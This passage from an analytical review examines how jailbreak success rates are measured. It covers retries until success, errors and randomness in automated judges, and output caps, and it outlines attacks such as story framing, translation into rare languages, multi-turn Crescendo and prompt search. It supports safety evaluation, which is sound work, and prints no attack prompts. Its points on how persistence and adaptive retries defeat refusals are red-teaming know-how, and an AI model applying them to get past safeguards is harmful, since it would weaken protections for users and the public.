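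Some requests may have p = 0, for instance because a filter always blocks them. A Beta distribution rules this out and predicts that ASR eventually reaches 100%. The SABER paper offers a version with a fixed share of unbreakable requests, in which ASR levels off below 100%. Data from a limited number of attempts can't establish that share. If a request fails 1,000 times in a row, p could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, and a request with p = 0.3% would very probably succeed at least once in the next 1,000 attempts.

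Most of Biroli's runs altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the language model, which a user of a chat service can't do, although the same kind of statistical model also fit the results of a smaller test that altered the text. Responses stopped at 96 tokens, and a human audit found that most of the main judge's positive labels were wrong. The trap model still predicted better than the Beta distribution when Biroli repeated the forecasts with a stricter judge and with labels on which both judges agreed, so the shape of the curves is better supported than the success rates they show.

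If a model either refuses or complies, and refusal is much more likely, a compliance probability of p at temperature 1 should become about p^(1/T) at temperature T. Biroli tested this rule by sampling 100 requests at four other temperatures and found that it overstates the effect of both raising and lowering the temperature. The trap model, in which temperature affects η but not α, reduced the prediction error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5.

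### Rare failures across many different queries

An attacker who keeps retrying one request is not a developer's only concern. A deployed model receives huge numbers of different queries, and each of them may have a small chance of producing something dangerous. If every query gets one response, the probability of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n),

where p_i is the probability for query i. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict this risk, and the highest p among n queries, from a much smaller set.

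Their method uses only the most dangerous queries in the test set. It converts each query's success probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries needed to find a score that high. Suppose the highest p is typically 0.0001 among 100 queries and 0.01 among 1,000. Then −log p halves, from 9.2 to 4.6, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the highest p should be about 0.1 among 10,000 queries and 0.32 among 100,000. The model would look safe in a test with 1,000 queries, although a set of 100,000 probably contains a query that works about one time in three.

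Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest p among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. Their method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

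Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a program can calculate it without sampling. The probability that the model gives any harmful answer is higher and harder to measure. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

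The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't change tactics after a refusal. The estimators from Kazdan and colleagues and from SABER also assume that a prompt's success probability p stays fixed across attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal could therefore exceed all of these forecasts.

### How many attempts to run

A single any-of-k figure does not show how quickly the successes came. If one model complies immediately and another complies on the tenth attempt, both models count as failures at k = 10, as Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Under Pressure*. They propose plotting the success rate against the computation used so far. For an attack that puts requests into various templates, ASR after ten attempts was 99% on the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested and 94% on the largest, but reaching 50% took 8.2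 trillion operations on the smallest and 22.8 trillion on the largest.

Part of that difference is because a larger model needs more computation for each response. An attacker using a commercial service pays per token instead of running the model, so plotting success against the number of attempts or the price may be more informative. Either plot would show more than the success rate at k = 10 alone.

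In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) recommend sampling only about three responses per prompt, which they concluded captures "most of the observable vulnerability". They sampled up to five responses per JailbreakBench request and counted a success if any response was harmful. The success rate rose most between one response and a moderate number, and more slowly after that.

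The finding supports sampling more than once, but three responses are too few to measure what a persistent attacker could obtain. The models included DistilGPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, all far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. The labels came from simple rules that looked for refusals and for harmful or instruction-like text. Chao and colleagues found that this kind of phrase matching agreed poorly with experts. More importantly, an experiment that stops at five responses can't show how many failures would appear after the fifth.

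A curve can flatten early even when many failures remain. Suppose 10% of prompts have p = 0.5 and the other 90% have p = 0.01. The any-of-k rate is 5.9% with one response, 11.4% with three and 14.1% with five. The first two extra responses add 5.5 points and the next two add only 2.7, so the curve appears to be flattening. But with 100 responses the rate is 67%. Luo and Gowda could have seen the same early pattern with or without a large group of prompts that rarely fail.

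Larger samples from real models confirm that the rate can keep rising. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B described earlier, some StrongREJECT requests produced their first failure only after the fifth response. In the SABER data, ASR for one attack on GPT-4.1 mini rose from 84% at 20 attempts to 93% at 50 and almost 100% at 1,000.

Three responses per prompt can still improve an estimate of the per-response rate, p, and show that a prompt's outcome varies, but they usually miss rare failures. If p is 1%, the chance that at least one of three responses is harmful is 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%, and raising that chance to 95% takes 299 responses. Three responses give a 95% chance of seeing a failure only if p is at least about 63%, and a single greedy response to such a prompt would usually be harmful anyway.

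## When repeated attempts count harmless answers as harmful

An any-of-k test counts a jailbreak as successful if the judge flags at least one of the k responses to a request as harmful. Each extra attempt gives the target model another chance to produce a harmful answer, which causes the real growth described in the previous section, but it also gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless answer by mistake. False flags that barely affect the measured success rate with one response per prompt can account for most of the recorded successes with a hundred.

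### How small errors add up

Let f be the judge's false positive rate, the probability that it flags a harmless response. If the target model never gives a harmful answer and the judge's mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false flag in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f = 0.5%, this is about 39% after 100 attempts, so a tester would report an attack success rate of about 39% for a model that gave no harmful answers.

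| False positive rate | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 2% | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | over 99.9% |

To keep false successes below 5% after 100 attempts, the judge can wrongly flag at most about one in 2,000 harmless responses. Demonstrating that accuracy with 95% confidence would take about 5,800 harmless responses without a single false flag. Chao et al. and Souly et al. tested judges on human-labelled sets of 300 and 1,361 responses, respectively.

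Suppose 0.1% of responses are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those and a fraction f = 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 590 flags are correct, so the judge's precision is about 15%.

If 20% of responses were harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 98%. Precision therefore depends on how common harmful responses are, and is lowest in tests for rare failures. If every request had a 0.1% chance of a harmful response, the true any-of-100 rate would be 9.5%, but the rate measured with this judge would be 45%.

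A tester who knows the judge's error rates can try to correct for them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the relation between the true share of harmful responses, h, and the share that the judge flags:

flagged share = s × h + f × (1 − h),

where s is the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it catches. Solving for h gives (flagged share − f) / (s − f). In the example, the flagged share is 0.59% and the formula correctly returns 0.1%. But a tester who believed that f was 0.6% instead of 0.5% would get a negative number. The correction works well when harm is common and breaks down when harm is rarer than the judge's mistakes.

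These calculations assume that the judge errs independently on each response. That assumption fails if both the target model and the judge are deterministic, because repeating a prompt then produces the same verdict. It also fails if the judge errs only on certain requests. An average f of 0.5% could mean that the judge flags every answer to one request in 200 and no harmless answer to the rest, in which case the false any-of-k rate would stay at 0.5% for any k. Real judges' errors probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully repeated, so the formula shows how large the problem can get but doesn't measure its size in a given benchmark.

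### One hundred answers to each plain request

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak and sampled 100 responses to each at temperature 0.8. It compared three automated judges under the any-of-k rule.

| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the response | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier from Huang and colleagues | 0% | 80% |
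| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual check | not done | about 42% |

The 100% success rate means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request. In a test with one response per request, phrase matching counted no responses as successful, so its errors would have gone unnoticed.

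The 42% figure is rough because one author checked the answers by hand using subjective criteria, but it still suggests that much of the growth was real. Llama 2 refused all 50 requests when it gave one response to each, but with repeated attempts it seems to have given a harmful answer to around 20 of them at least once. Phrase matching more than doubled that count.

A judge's error rate can also depend on the attack. In the same paper, one attack translated each request into four languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back into English. Its ASR, averaged over three target models, was 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by the StrongREJECT-style judge. Phrase matching ranked the attack first among eight, and the StrongREJECT-style judge ranked it last. The researchers found that 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses merely translated the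 request back into English.

DeepInception, an attack that places the request inside a science-fiction story, had an ASR of 0% under the trained classifier and 37.3% under the StrongREJECT-style judge. For the translation attack, the classifier gave the higher rate, so the judges differed in more than strictness. Without human labels for individual responses, nobody can tell how much of this disagreement comes from errors and how much from different definitions of harm.

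Changing the number of attempts reversed another ranking, this time with the same judge. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack to a single search and gave DeepInception five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%.

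The reversal shows that the original ranking depended on the budgets, but it doesn't show which attack is better. A single search produces fewer responses but also explores fewer starting points, and the researchers ran each version only once. Some of DeepInception's extra successes could also be harmless responses that the judge marked as harmful, since five responses give the judge five chances to make that mistake.

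### Human checks of flagged responses

Biroli measured the errors of two judges using the 4 million responses that Qwen2.5-3B gave to 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests. Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, flagged 4.4% of the responses as harmful, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 responses by hand in a blind audit, sampling from each combination of the judges' verdicts, and left out 37 unclear cases. A response counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in a degraded form.

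| | Granite Guardian | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged responses that were harmful | 14% | 79% |
| Share of known harmful responses that the judge caught | 85% | 30% |

"Known" harmful responses are the harmful ones that at least one judge flagged. The stricter judge avoided most of the false flags but also missed most of the harmful responses. Of the responses that both judges flagged, 88% were harmful.

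Both judges missed more than the table suggests. Of 96 responses that neither had flagged, Biroli found three harmful. That rate implies that both judges missed about 120,000 harmful responses among the 3.8 million that neither flagged, compared with about 29,000 that at least one caught. The estimate is based on only three harmful responses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40,000 to 340,000.

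If the central estimate is right, about 3.7% of all responses were harmful, close to the 4.4% that Granite flagged. Granite's per-response rate would then be nearly correct even though 86% of its flags were wrong, because its false flags happened to offset the harmful responses it missed. A tester who compared only the totals would conclude that the judge worked well. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that two rates can match even when the labels behind them differ.

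Judging errors may not balance out in a similar way in an any-of-k rate. Under Granite's labels, all 400 requests had at least one success in 10,000 attempts. Under HarmBench's labels, five had none, and 39 had none if both judges had to agree. For the 20 requests that were hardest to break, only 2 of 97 responses that only Granite flagged were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to these requests. At that rate, a request that never gets a harmful response would still look broken 76% of the time after 100 attempts.

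Even with a strict judge, false positives accumulate over enough attempts. The audit implies that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 0.06% of harmless responses. If those mistakes were independent and evenly spread, 6% of requests that received only harmless responses would be counted as jailbroken after 100 attempts, and nearly all of them after 10,000.

The mistakes may cluster when an attack alters the prompt. In a separate experiment on 30 requests, Biroli noticed that about 1% of the altered versions put the model into an unusual internal state. Granite flagged 65% of the responses produced in that state as harmful, while HarmBench flagged 0.4%. Most of Granite's flags there were probably false, although the audit didn't cover them separately. Someone who tries 100 altered versions of a request has about a 63% chance of triggering that state at least once.

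How much judges disagree also depends on the model and the attack. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT's small trained judge on 5,269,564 responses. The gap between the judges' results reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. In another comparison, the gap between judges differed even among several models derived from the same Mistral 7B model. A new defence could therefore appear to lower ASR by changing the style of responses in a way that makes one judge misclassify them.

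The comparison is very large, but it measures how often judges disagree, not how often they are wrong, since two judges can make the same mistake. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues also note that false positives raise measured success rates more for attacks that make many attempts than for attacks that test one finished prompt. They want papers to keep the two kinds of attack separate, and people to read the flagged responses wherever possible.

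### How much of the measured success is left

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people rate 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT's trained judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four target models and five attacks, including Hughes and colleagues' altered-prompt attack, run with up to 10,000 attempts per request. Ratings went from 1 to 5, and a response counted as harmful if it scored 3 (partial compliance) or higher. Only 1,437 responses (22%) did. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but the counts fit its remark that low ratings were the most common.

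They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and concluded that judges do only slightly better than chance. That conclusion is too broad. The StrongREJECT judge had already flagged every response in the subset as harmful, so easy cases such as plain refusals were missing, and StrongREJECT would itself score exactly 50%. The result is weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on all responses, but it does apply to an any-of-k test, because flagged responses decide the outcome.

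Schwinn and colleagues estimated the real ASR by multiplying each attack's measured ASR by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison on Gemma 3 1B, this correction moved the altered-prompt attack from the highest ASR to the lowest.

Multiplying by precision is reasonable if the attack stops at the first flag, since each success then depends on one response. It lowers the rate too much if a request has several flagged responses. With a precision of 22%, a single flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful, but the chance that at least one of ten independent flagged responses is harmful is 1 − 0.78^10, or 92%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. Stopping at the first flag can also end the search on a false flag, before it reaches a response that is actually harmful.

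Beyer and colleagues made the less severe correction in the sampling experiments described earlier, which used the same judge. Two people checked 400 flagged responses and confirmed 59% of the greedy ones and 54% of those that were the only flagged sample for their request. Beyer and colleagues then estimated the probability that each request had at least one correct flag.

| GCG attack | Measured | Corrected |
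|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one greedy response | 25% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 1B, any of 50 sampled responses | 73% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one greedy response | 32% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, any of 50 sampled responses | 65% | 62% |

The any-of-50 rates barely fell because most successful requests had several flagged responses. The corrected greedy rates don't match the stated method of multiplying by 59%, which would have given 15% for Gemma and 19% for Llama. They fit a precision of about 79%, so either the 59% or the table is wrong. The gap between one response and 50 remains large with either figure.

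The correction for 50 responses assumes that flags on the same request are right or wrong independently. If a judge consistently misreads answers to one request, ten flags provide little more evidence than one. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The right correction therefore probably lies between the two, closer to the mild one where flags are frequent and to the severe one where a success depends on a single flag in thousands of attempts. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by checking every flagged response by hand.

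### When the judge itself is random

A language model judge can sample its verdict, so it may label the same response differently on different calls. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) focused on this randomness in *The Great Pretender*. They tested four attacks (the altered-prompt attack, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. TAP searches a tree of rewritten prompts, and Crescendo spreads a request over several turns of conversation. They used two versions of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges.

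Requiring ten harmful labels in a row instead of one lowered ASR by 12 to 24 points, except when the judge's temperature was 0. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. Requiring more harmful labels can never raise the count, so the informative result is the exception at temperature 0, not the direction of the change.

Two prompts can both get a harmful label half of the time for different reasons. The target model might answer the first prompt with clearly harmful content half of the time and clearly refuse the rest of the time, with the judge labeling every response correctly. For the second prompt, every response might be borderline, so the judge labels each one by chance.

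| Procedure | Target model varies | Judge varies |
|---|---|---|
| One response, one check | 50% | 50% |
| Ten new responses, one check each, all flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One response, ten checks, all flagged | 50% | 0.1% |

Only the last procedure distinguishes the two cases. Monteuuis and colleagues describe their measure as repeated calls to the judge, although in one passage they also mention generating the response again. The flat curves at judge temperature 0 fit the first description, because the target model normally ran at a temperature of 0.5, and new responses should have varied and still caused some decline. The experiment therefore measured how consistently the judge labels a response. It doesn't support the paper's suggestion that published jailbreaks often fail when repeated.

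The paper contradicts itself on the effect of judge temperature. The introduction says that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates single-check ASR by up to 54 points, but the results section reports that the same change lowers ASR by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop is for Crescendo, from 86% to 32% after ten checks. The results section is more credible, because when a response needs ten harmful labels to count, any inconsistency lowers ASR.

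That drop makes the judge look more erratic than it was. If every prompt labeled harmful at temperature 0 had the same chance q of being labeled harmful on each check at temperature 1, then q^10 = 32/86 and q is about 0.91. The judge would have changed its verdict on roughly one call in eleven, and a single check would have lowered the ASR only from 86% to about 78%.

An any-of-k rule counts a response as harmful if any of k judge calls flags it, so a judge whose labels vary randomly between calls can inflate the measured jailbreak success rate. If the judge labels a harmless response harmful on 10% of calls, independently each time, at least one of ten calls will flag it 65% of the time, while all ten will almost never flag it. The same judge can therefore make a model look dangerous in a benchmark that requires one flag and safe in a benchmark that requires all ten.

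The evidence comes from very few prompts. The results section mentions a set of 10, where one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. An appendix gives 1,000 prompts with five runs each, but the prompts reportedly came from a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests. Almost all the reported percentages are even numbers, as they would be with 10 prompts run five times each. If that was the setup, a 12-point drop is six verdicts out of 50, and those 50 are not independent because each prompt appears five times. The fall for Crescendo is too large to be chance alone, but the smaller effects and the differences between models are uncertain.

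The same limits apply to the effect of the target model's temperature. Changing it from 0 to 1 moved ASR by up to 18 points in no consistent direction, and Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that papers need not report it. But they tested prompts that had already succeeded during the attack, which tend to have a high p and so leave little room for the rise that Park and colleagues saw with a weak attack.

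Repeated checks can also make the attack more selective. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful labels instead of one to accept a prompt during the search, the ASR after ten later checks rose by 12 to 30 points. The stricter search discards responses that were labeled harmful by chance but keeps harmless ones that the judge labels harmful every time, so part of the increase could come from prompts that exploit this error.

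Repeated checks can help only up to a point. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 responses are harmful and get a harmful label on 95% of calls. Another 1,000 are harmless but borderline, with a 30% chance of a harmful label on each call. A further 100 are harmless but always get a harmful label, and the rest never do. If a response is accepted only when every check labels it harmful, 19% of accepted responses are harmful after one check. The share rises to 43% after five checks, because almost all the borderline responses are gone. It falls to 37% after ten, because the extra checks keep removing harmful responses but never remove the harmless ones that always get a harmful label.

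Setting the judge's temperature to 0 likewise makes its labels repeatable but not necessarily correct. If the judge runs on a commercial service, its labels may still vary. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Claude models at temperature 0. The answers matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. These were free-form answers, and a one-word verdict would probably vary less.

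### Whether requiring success every time understates risk

The all-of-k rate, which counts a prompt only if all k responses are harmful, understates the risk from an attacker who can retry. If half of the responses to a prompt are harmful, ten new responses will almost never all be harmful, but at least one of them will be 99.9% of the time. A model could have an all-of-k rate near zero and still answer every harmful request on the second or third try.

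The all-of-k rate suits an attacker who needs a prompt to work every time, but judge errors can make it too low. If a prompt always produces harmful answers and the judge has an independent 90% chance of recognising each one, it will label all ten answers from ten attempts as harmful only about 35% of the time. A tester could wrongly conclude that the jailbreak is unreliable.

Repeated checks of one response and repeated responses to one prompt need different rules. Checking a response several times helps establish whether it is harmful, and requiring strict agreement between the checks reduces random false flags. Sampling several responses to a prompt shows how often the target model fails, and how to combine those results depends on the attacker. A tester can require several harmful labels for each response and still count the jailbreak as successful if only one response in a hundred meets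 that standard.

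## What an output cap does to the measured rate

A judge can label only the text it receives, and an output cap limits the length of that text. Suppose a model would write 800 tokens in reply to an attack prompt, with the harmful instructions starting at token 300. JailbreakBench's default cap of 150 tokens would cut off the reply before any of them appear. Even a perfect judge would label the text harmless, although a user without that cap would have received the instructions.

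A test that stops at token T can't record harm that would have appeared later in the output. Statisticians call this censoring. It also occurs in medical trials, where a study that follows patients for two years can't record a relapse in the third.

### Harm that appears after the cap

Let p again be the probability that a sampled response is harmful, now specifically when the model writes it to the end. Let F(T) be the share of harmful responses that the judge can recognise from their first T tokens. If the judge never flags a harmless response, then

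measured per-response rate = p × F(T).

The table shows an invented case in which every prompt has p = 20%. Half of the harmful responses are recognisable after 150 tokens and 90% after 512.

| Output cap | F(T) | Measured per-response rate | Measured any-of-10 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens | 0.5 | 10% | 65.1% |
| 512 tokens | 0.9 | 18% | 86.3% |
| None | 1 | 20% | 89.3% |

The 150-token cap halves the per-response rate but lowers the any-of-10 rate by only about a quarter, because an attacker who gets ten responses has ten chances to get one in which the harm appears early. Extra responses offset the cap only if that timing varies between responses to the same request. If a request calls for a long program whose harm is never recognisable within the first 150 tokens, F(150) is zero for that request, and even a thousand attempts would produce no recorded success.

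A cap can also change which attack looks stronger. Suppose one attack wraps the request in a story and has p = 30%, but only 30% of its harmful responses are recognisable as harmful within 150 tokens. A blunter attack has p = 15%, and 90% of its harmful responses are recognisable by then. The story attack is twice as successful without a cap, but with a 150-token cap its measured rate is 9%, compared with 13.5% for the blunter attack.

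Ordinary chat models write from left to right, so the cap doesn't affect the text before it. A response capped at 150 tokens is therefore the beginning of a longer response the model could have written. A tester who has stored long responses can cut copies at 150, 256 and 512 tokens, send each copy to the judge, and see how the measured rate depends on T without generating anything new.

Testers who have only capped responses can still limit the error if they know which responses ended naturally. Suppose that out of 100 responses capped at 150 tokens, the judge correctly flags 10 as harmful, 60 end naturally without any harm, and 30 reach the cap with no harm so far. Without the cap, those 30 could all have stayed harmless or all turned harmful, so the share of harmful responses would be between 10% and 40%. Short refusals usually end well before the cap, so the range is narrow for a model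 that refuses almost everything.

If the deployed service has the same cap as the test, the cap doesn't distort the result, because p × F(T) is then the rate at which users receive recognisable harm in a single response. But users can often ask the model to continue, and a test that ends after one capped response misses any harm that appears in the continuation.

### Why the direction of the error depends on the judge

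Real judges also flag some harmless responses, and a cap can change how often they do so. Let f(T) be the share of harmless responses that the judge flags when it receives only the first T tokens. The measured rate is then

p × F(T) + (1 − p) × f(T).

This is the previous section's relation between true and flagged harm, except that both of the judge's error rates now depend on the cap. Raising T tends to increase the first term but can reduce the second, so the total can rise or fall.

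The second term can be large under phrase matching. Suppose p is 10% and 30% of the harmless responses begin agreeably and refuse only after token 50. With a cap of 50 tokens, phrase matching counts all of these as successes and gives a rate of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. With a cap of 512 tokens, perhaps 5% of the harmless responses still contain no listed refusal phrase, and the rate is 14.5%, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both tests.

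If the rule searches the whole response for refusal phrases, a longer cap can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged, because extending the same response can add a refusal phrase but can't remove one. The lower rate isn't always more accurate, since a harmful answer that ends with an apology can also match a phrase on the list and be relabeled as safe.

Under an output cap, judges that look for an attempt at the harmful behaviour can err in both directions. The HarmBench classifier counts clear attempts as successes, but its written criteria (Mazeika et al.) exclude vague or very short instances of the behaviour. If the request is for code, the response must contain relevant code, not just comments or instructions. A response that explains a program for its first 150 tokens would therefore fail under a 150-token cap, even if working code followed. A response that starts with the code could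 count as a success even though the cap removes most of the program, including the parts that would have shown whether the model produced anything useful.

A short cap usually lowers the results of judges that require detail, such as the JailbreakBench judge and the StrongREJECT score. Suppose a complete answer earns StrongREJECT's top rating of 5 both for being specific and for being convincing, and so scores 1. If the cap removes the second half and the ratings drop to 3 and 4, the score falls to 0.625. An earlier cut might lower the ratings to 2 and 3 and the score to 0.375. With a success threshold of 0.5, the first cut doesn't change the ASR, while the second turns a success into a failure. The average score falls in both cases, so it can show the effect of a cap that is too mild to change the ASR.

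| Judge | What a short cap can remove | Likely error in the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | A refusal later in the response | Too high |
| Classifier that credits attempts | The start of the attempt, or proof that it leads nowhere | Either direction |
| Judge that requires specific details | The details | Too low |
| Quality score | The rest of the answer | Too low |

These are tendencies, because the effect of a cap also depends on how the target model writes. If a model always refuses in its first sentence, even phrase matching gives nearly the same result at 50 tokens as at 5,000. The largest errors come from responses that switch between refusing and complying partway through, which the next section covers.

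### Two experiments on output length

Mazeika and colleagues found that varying the output length changed ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching rules of earlier papers. This result doesn't show how much a cap would affect ASR when a trained classifier or a language model judge scores the outputs. Because the earlier papers had no standard length, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that comparisons between them were "effectively meaningless".

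HarmBench addresses the problem with a classifier that it describes as more robust to output length, and by fixing the output length at 512 tokens. It chose 512 "to allow the metric to converge", meaning that extra tokens beyond this point should hardly change the rate. Whether the rate converges by then depends on how many tokens the target model writes before it reaches the harmful content. The models in the original benchmark were mostly chat models from 2023, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. A model that writes longer introductions, or that reasons before answering, could need far more than 512 tokens.

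A more recent experiment found that the output cap had little effect on ASR. Shukla and colleagues tested caps of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens before choosing one for FrankensteinBench. They used greedy decoding and a validation set of 1,004 harmful requests, and averaged the results over 15 models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. ASR was slightly higher at 2,048 tokens than at the other caps, so they adopted that value.

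Their judge, Gemma 3 27B, was much stricter than phrase matching. It was instructed to label a response harmful only if the response addressed the request directly and gave enough information to help someone carry out the harmful activity. The flat result suggests that F(256) in the formula was already close to F(4,096), meaning that the first 256 tokens of most harmful responses contained enough for this judge to label them harmful. It could also mean that the judge labeled responses harmful when their opening only suggested that useful information would follow.

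The two findings are compatible because matching refusal phrases and judging useful content depend on different parts of a response. The findings also cover different output lengths. Shukla and colleagues tested nothing below 256 tokens, so their result does not justify a cap of 150, and F(T) probably rises fastest in the first few hundred tokens.

An average over 15 models can also hide changes that cancel out. Six of the models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and four distilled from DeepSeek-R1, normally write out their reasoning before they answer. At 256 tokens, many of their responses would end before the answer starts. If the judge received the reasoning, it may have found harmful content there. If it received only final answers, the rates for these six models would likely be much lower at 256 tokens, and the rates for the other nine would have to be higher for the average to stay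 flat.

ASR peaks at 2,048 tokens and drops slightly at 4,096, so censoring is not the only effect of the cap. Under greedy decoding, a 4,096-token response should begin with the same 2,048 tokens as the shorter version. If the extra text could only reveal harm, ASR would never fall when the cap rises. The drop implies that some labels changed from harmful to harmless. The extra text may have changed the judge's verdict, or numerical differences between runs may have changed the responses.

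Testers cap responses mainly because long ones take a lot of computing time. With the 2,048-token cap, Shukla and colleagues needed 60 to 80 hours to generate one model's responses to all 11,279 requests under a single jailbreak, and about 30 more hours to judge them. They estimate that repeating the whole experiment on one graphics processor would take about 107,000 hours. If a cap of 256 tokens gives almost the same ASR, it could save most of the generation time, but a tester can only find out whether it does by trying longer responses on the same models.

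### When the judge receives only part of the response

Limiting the judge's input has the same effect on the measured rate as capping the target model's output, but it is easier to overlook. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels and cut each response to its first 512 tokens before scoring it. The StrongREJECT package has similar default limits for two of its judges.

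If the target model can write at most T tokens and the judge receives at most J of them, the measured rate is the smaller of p × F(T) and p × F(J). Suppose a tester keeps J at 512 and raises T from 512 to 2,048. The model writes up to four times as much text, but the judge receives the same tokens as before, so ASR doesn't change. The tester could wrongly conclude that output length has no effect on this model.

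If a cap on the judge's input cuts off the harmful part of a response, the test records the response as safe even though the model has produced text an attacker could use. With a cap on generation, the model never produces the later text. Testers can correct the first error by judging the full stored responses again, but a cap on generation requires a new run.

A 512-token limit can also allow different amounts of text for the target model and the judge, because models divide text into tokens differently. A response that is 512 tokens for the target model may be 450 or 600 for the judge. Even when the two limits are equal, the judge's limit may still cut off the end of some responses.

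Gao's results give a rough check on how much harm the cut concealed. The set contained 596 HarmBench responses, each labelled by three human annotators. The HarmBench classifier flagged 97.4% of the responses that the annotators had labelled harmful, so at most 2.6% of them could have depended on text after token 512. The other three judges, general chat models given a short instruction, flagged between 6% and 65%. The cut can't explain most of their misses, because the HarmBench classifier flagged nearly all the same responses from equally short text.

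Gao's result is weak evidence about longer outputs. HarmBench's own procedure stops each response at 512 tokens, so Gao's cut probably removed very little. The result could be quite different for 2,000-token responses.

The judge's output also has a length limit. Shukla and colleagues allowed their judge 32 tokens, which is plenty for a one-word rating. The same limit would cut off a judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the tester would then need a rule for responses without a label.

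### Reasoning models that never reach an answer

Reasoning models write a long passage of thinking before the final answer, and many services hide it from the user. An output cap of T tokens usually covers both parts. If the thinking takes R tokens, only T − R remain for the answer, and if R is larger than T, there is no answer. A cap of 512 tokens may be ample for an ordinary chat model but cut off a reasoning model before it finishes thinking.

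Suppose a tester runs 100 attack prompts. In 60 runs the model finishes thinking and answers, and 15 of those answers are harmful. The other 40 runs hit the output cap before the model finishes thinking. The reported rate is 15% if the tester counts those 40 runs as failed attacks, and 25% if the tester excludes them.

| Treatment of the 40 unfinished runs | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | 15% |
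| Leave them out | 25% |
| Send the thinking to the judge, which flags 20 | 35% |
| Apply phrase matching to the empty answers | 55% |

The last figure comes from phrase matching, which counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. Counting unfinished runs as harmless understates the rate, since some of them would have ended in harmful answers. Leaving them out gives the right rate only if they would have produced harmful answers as often as the finished runs did. That is doubtful, because a prompt that causes unusually long thinking may also be unusually likely, or unlikely, to get a harmful answer.

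Whether to judge the model's thinking as well as its answer depends on whether the service shows the thinking to users. Harmful details in visible thinking are as dangerous as in the answer, but if the thinking is hidden, those details don't reach the attacker. Judging the thinking can also produce false positives, because a model may describe the harmful request at length while working out why to refuse.

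Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) avoided most of these problems in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* by letting models think for up to 16,384 tokens. When a model reached that limit, they inserted the marker that ends the thinking and let the model write an answer of up to 1,024 tokens. They judged only final answers. They had to insert the marker in at most 0.88% of any model's runs, so how they treated unfinished runs could hardly affect their results.

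Forcing the model to answer early gives the judge something to label, but the answer is not the one the model would have given after thinking for its usual time. If many runs have to be forced, the test partly measures a different way of using the model.

### Shorter thinking can change the answer

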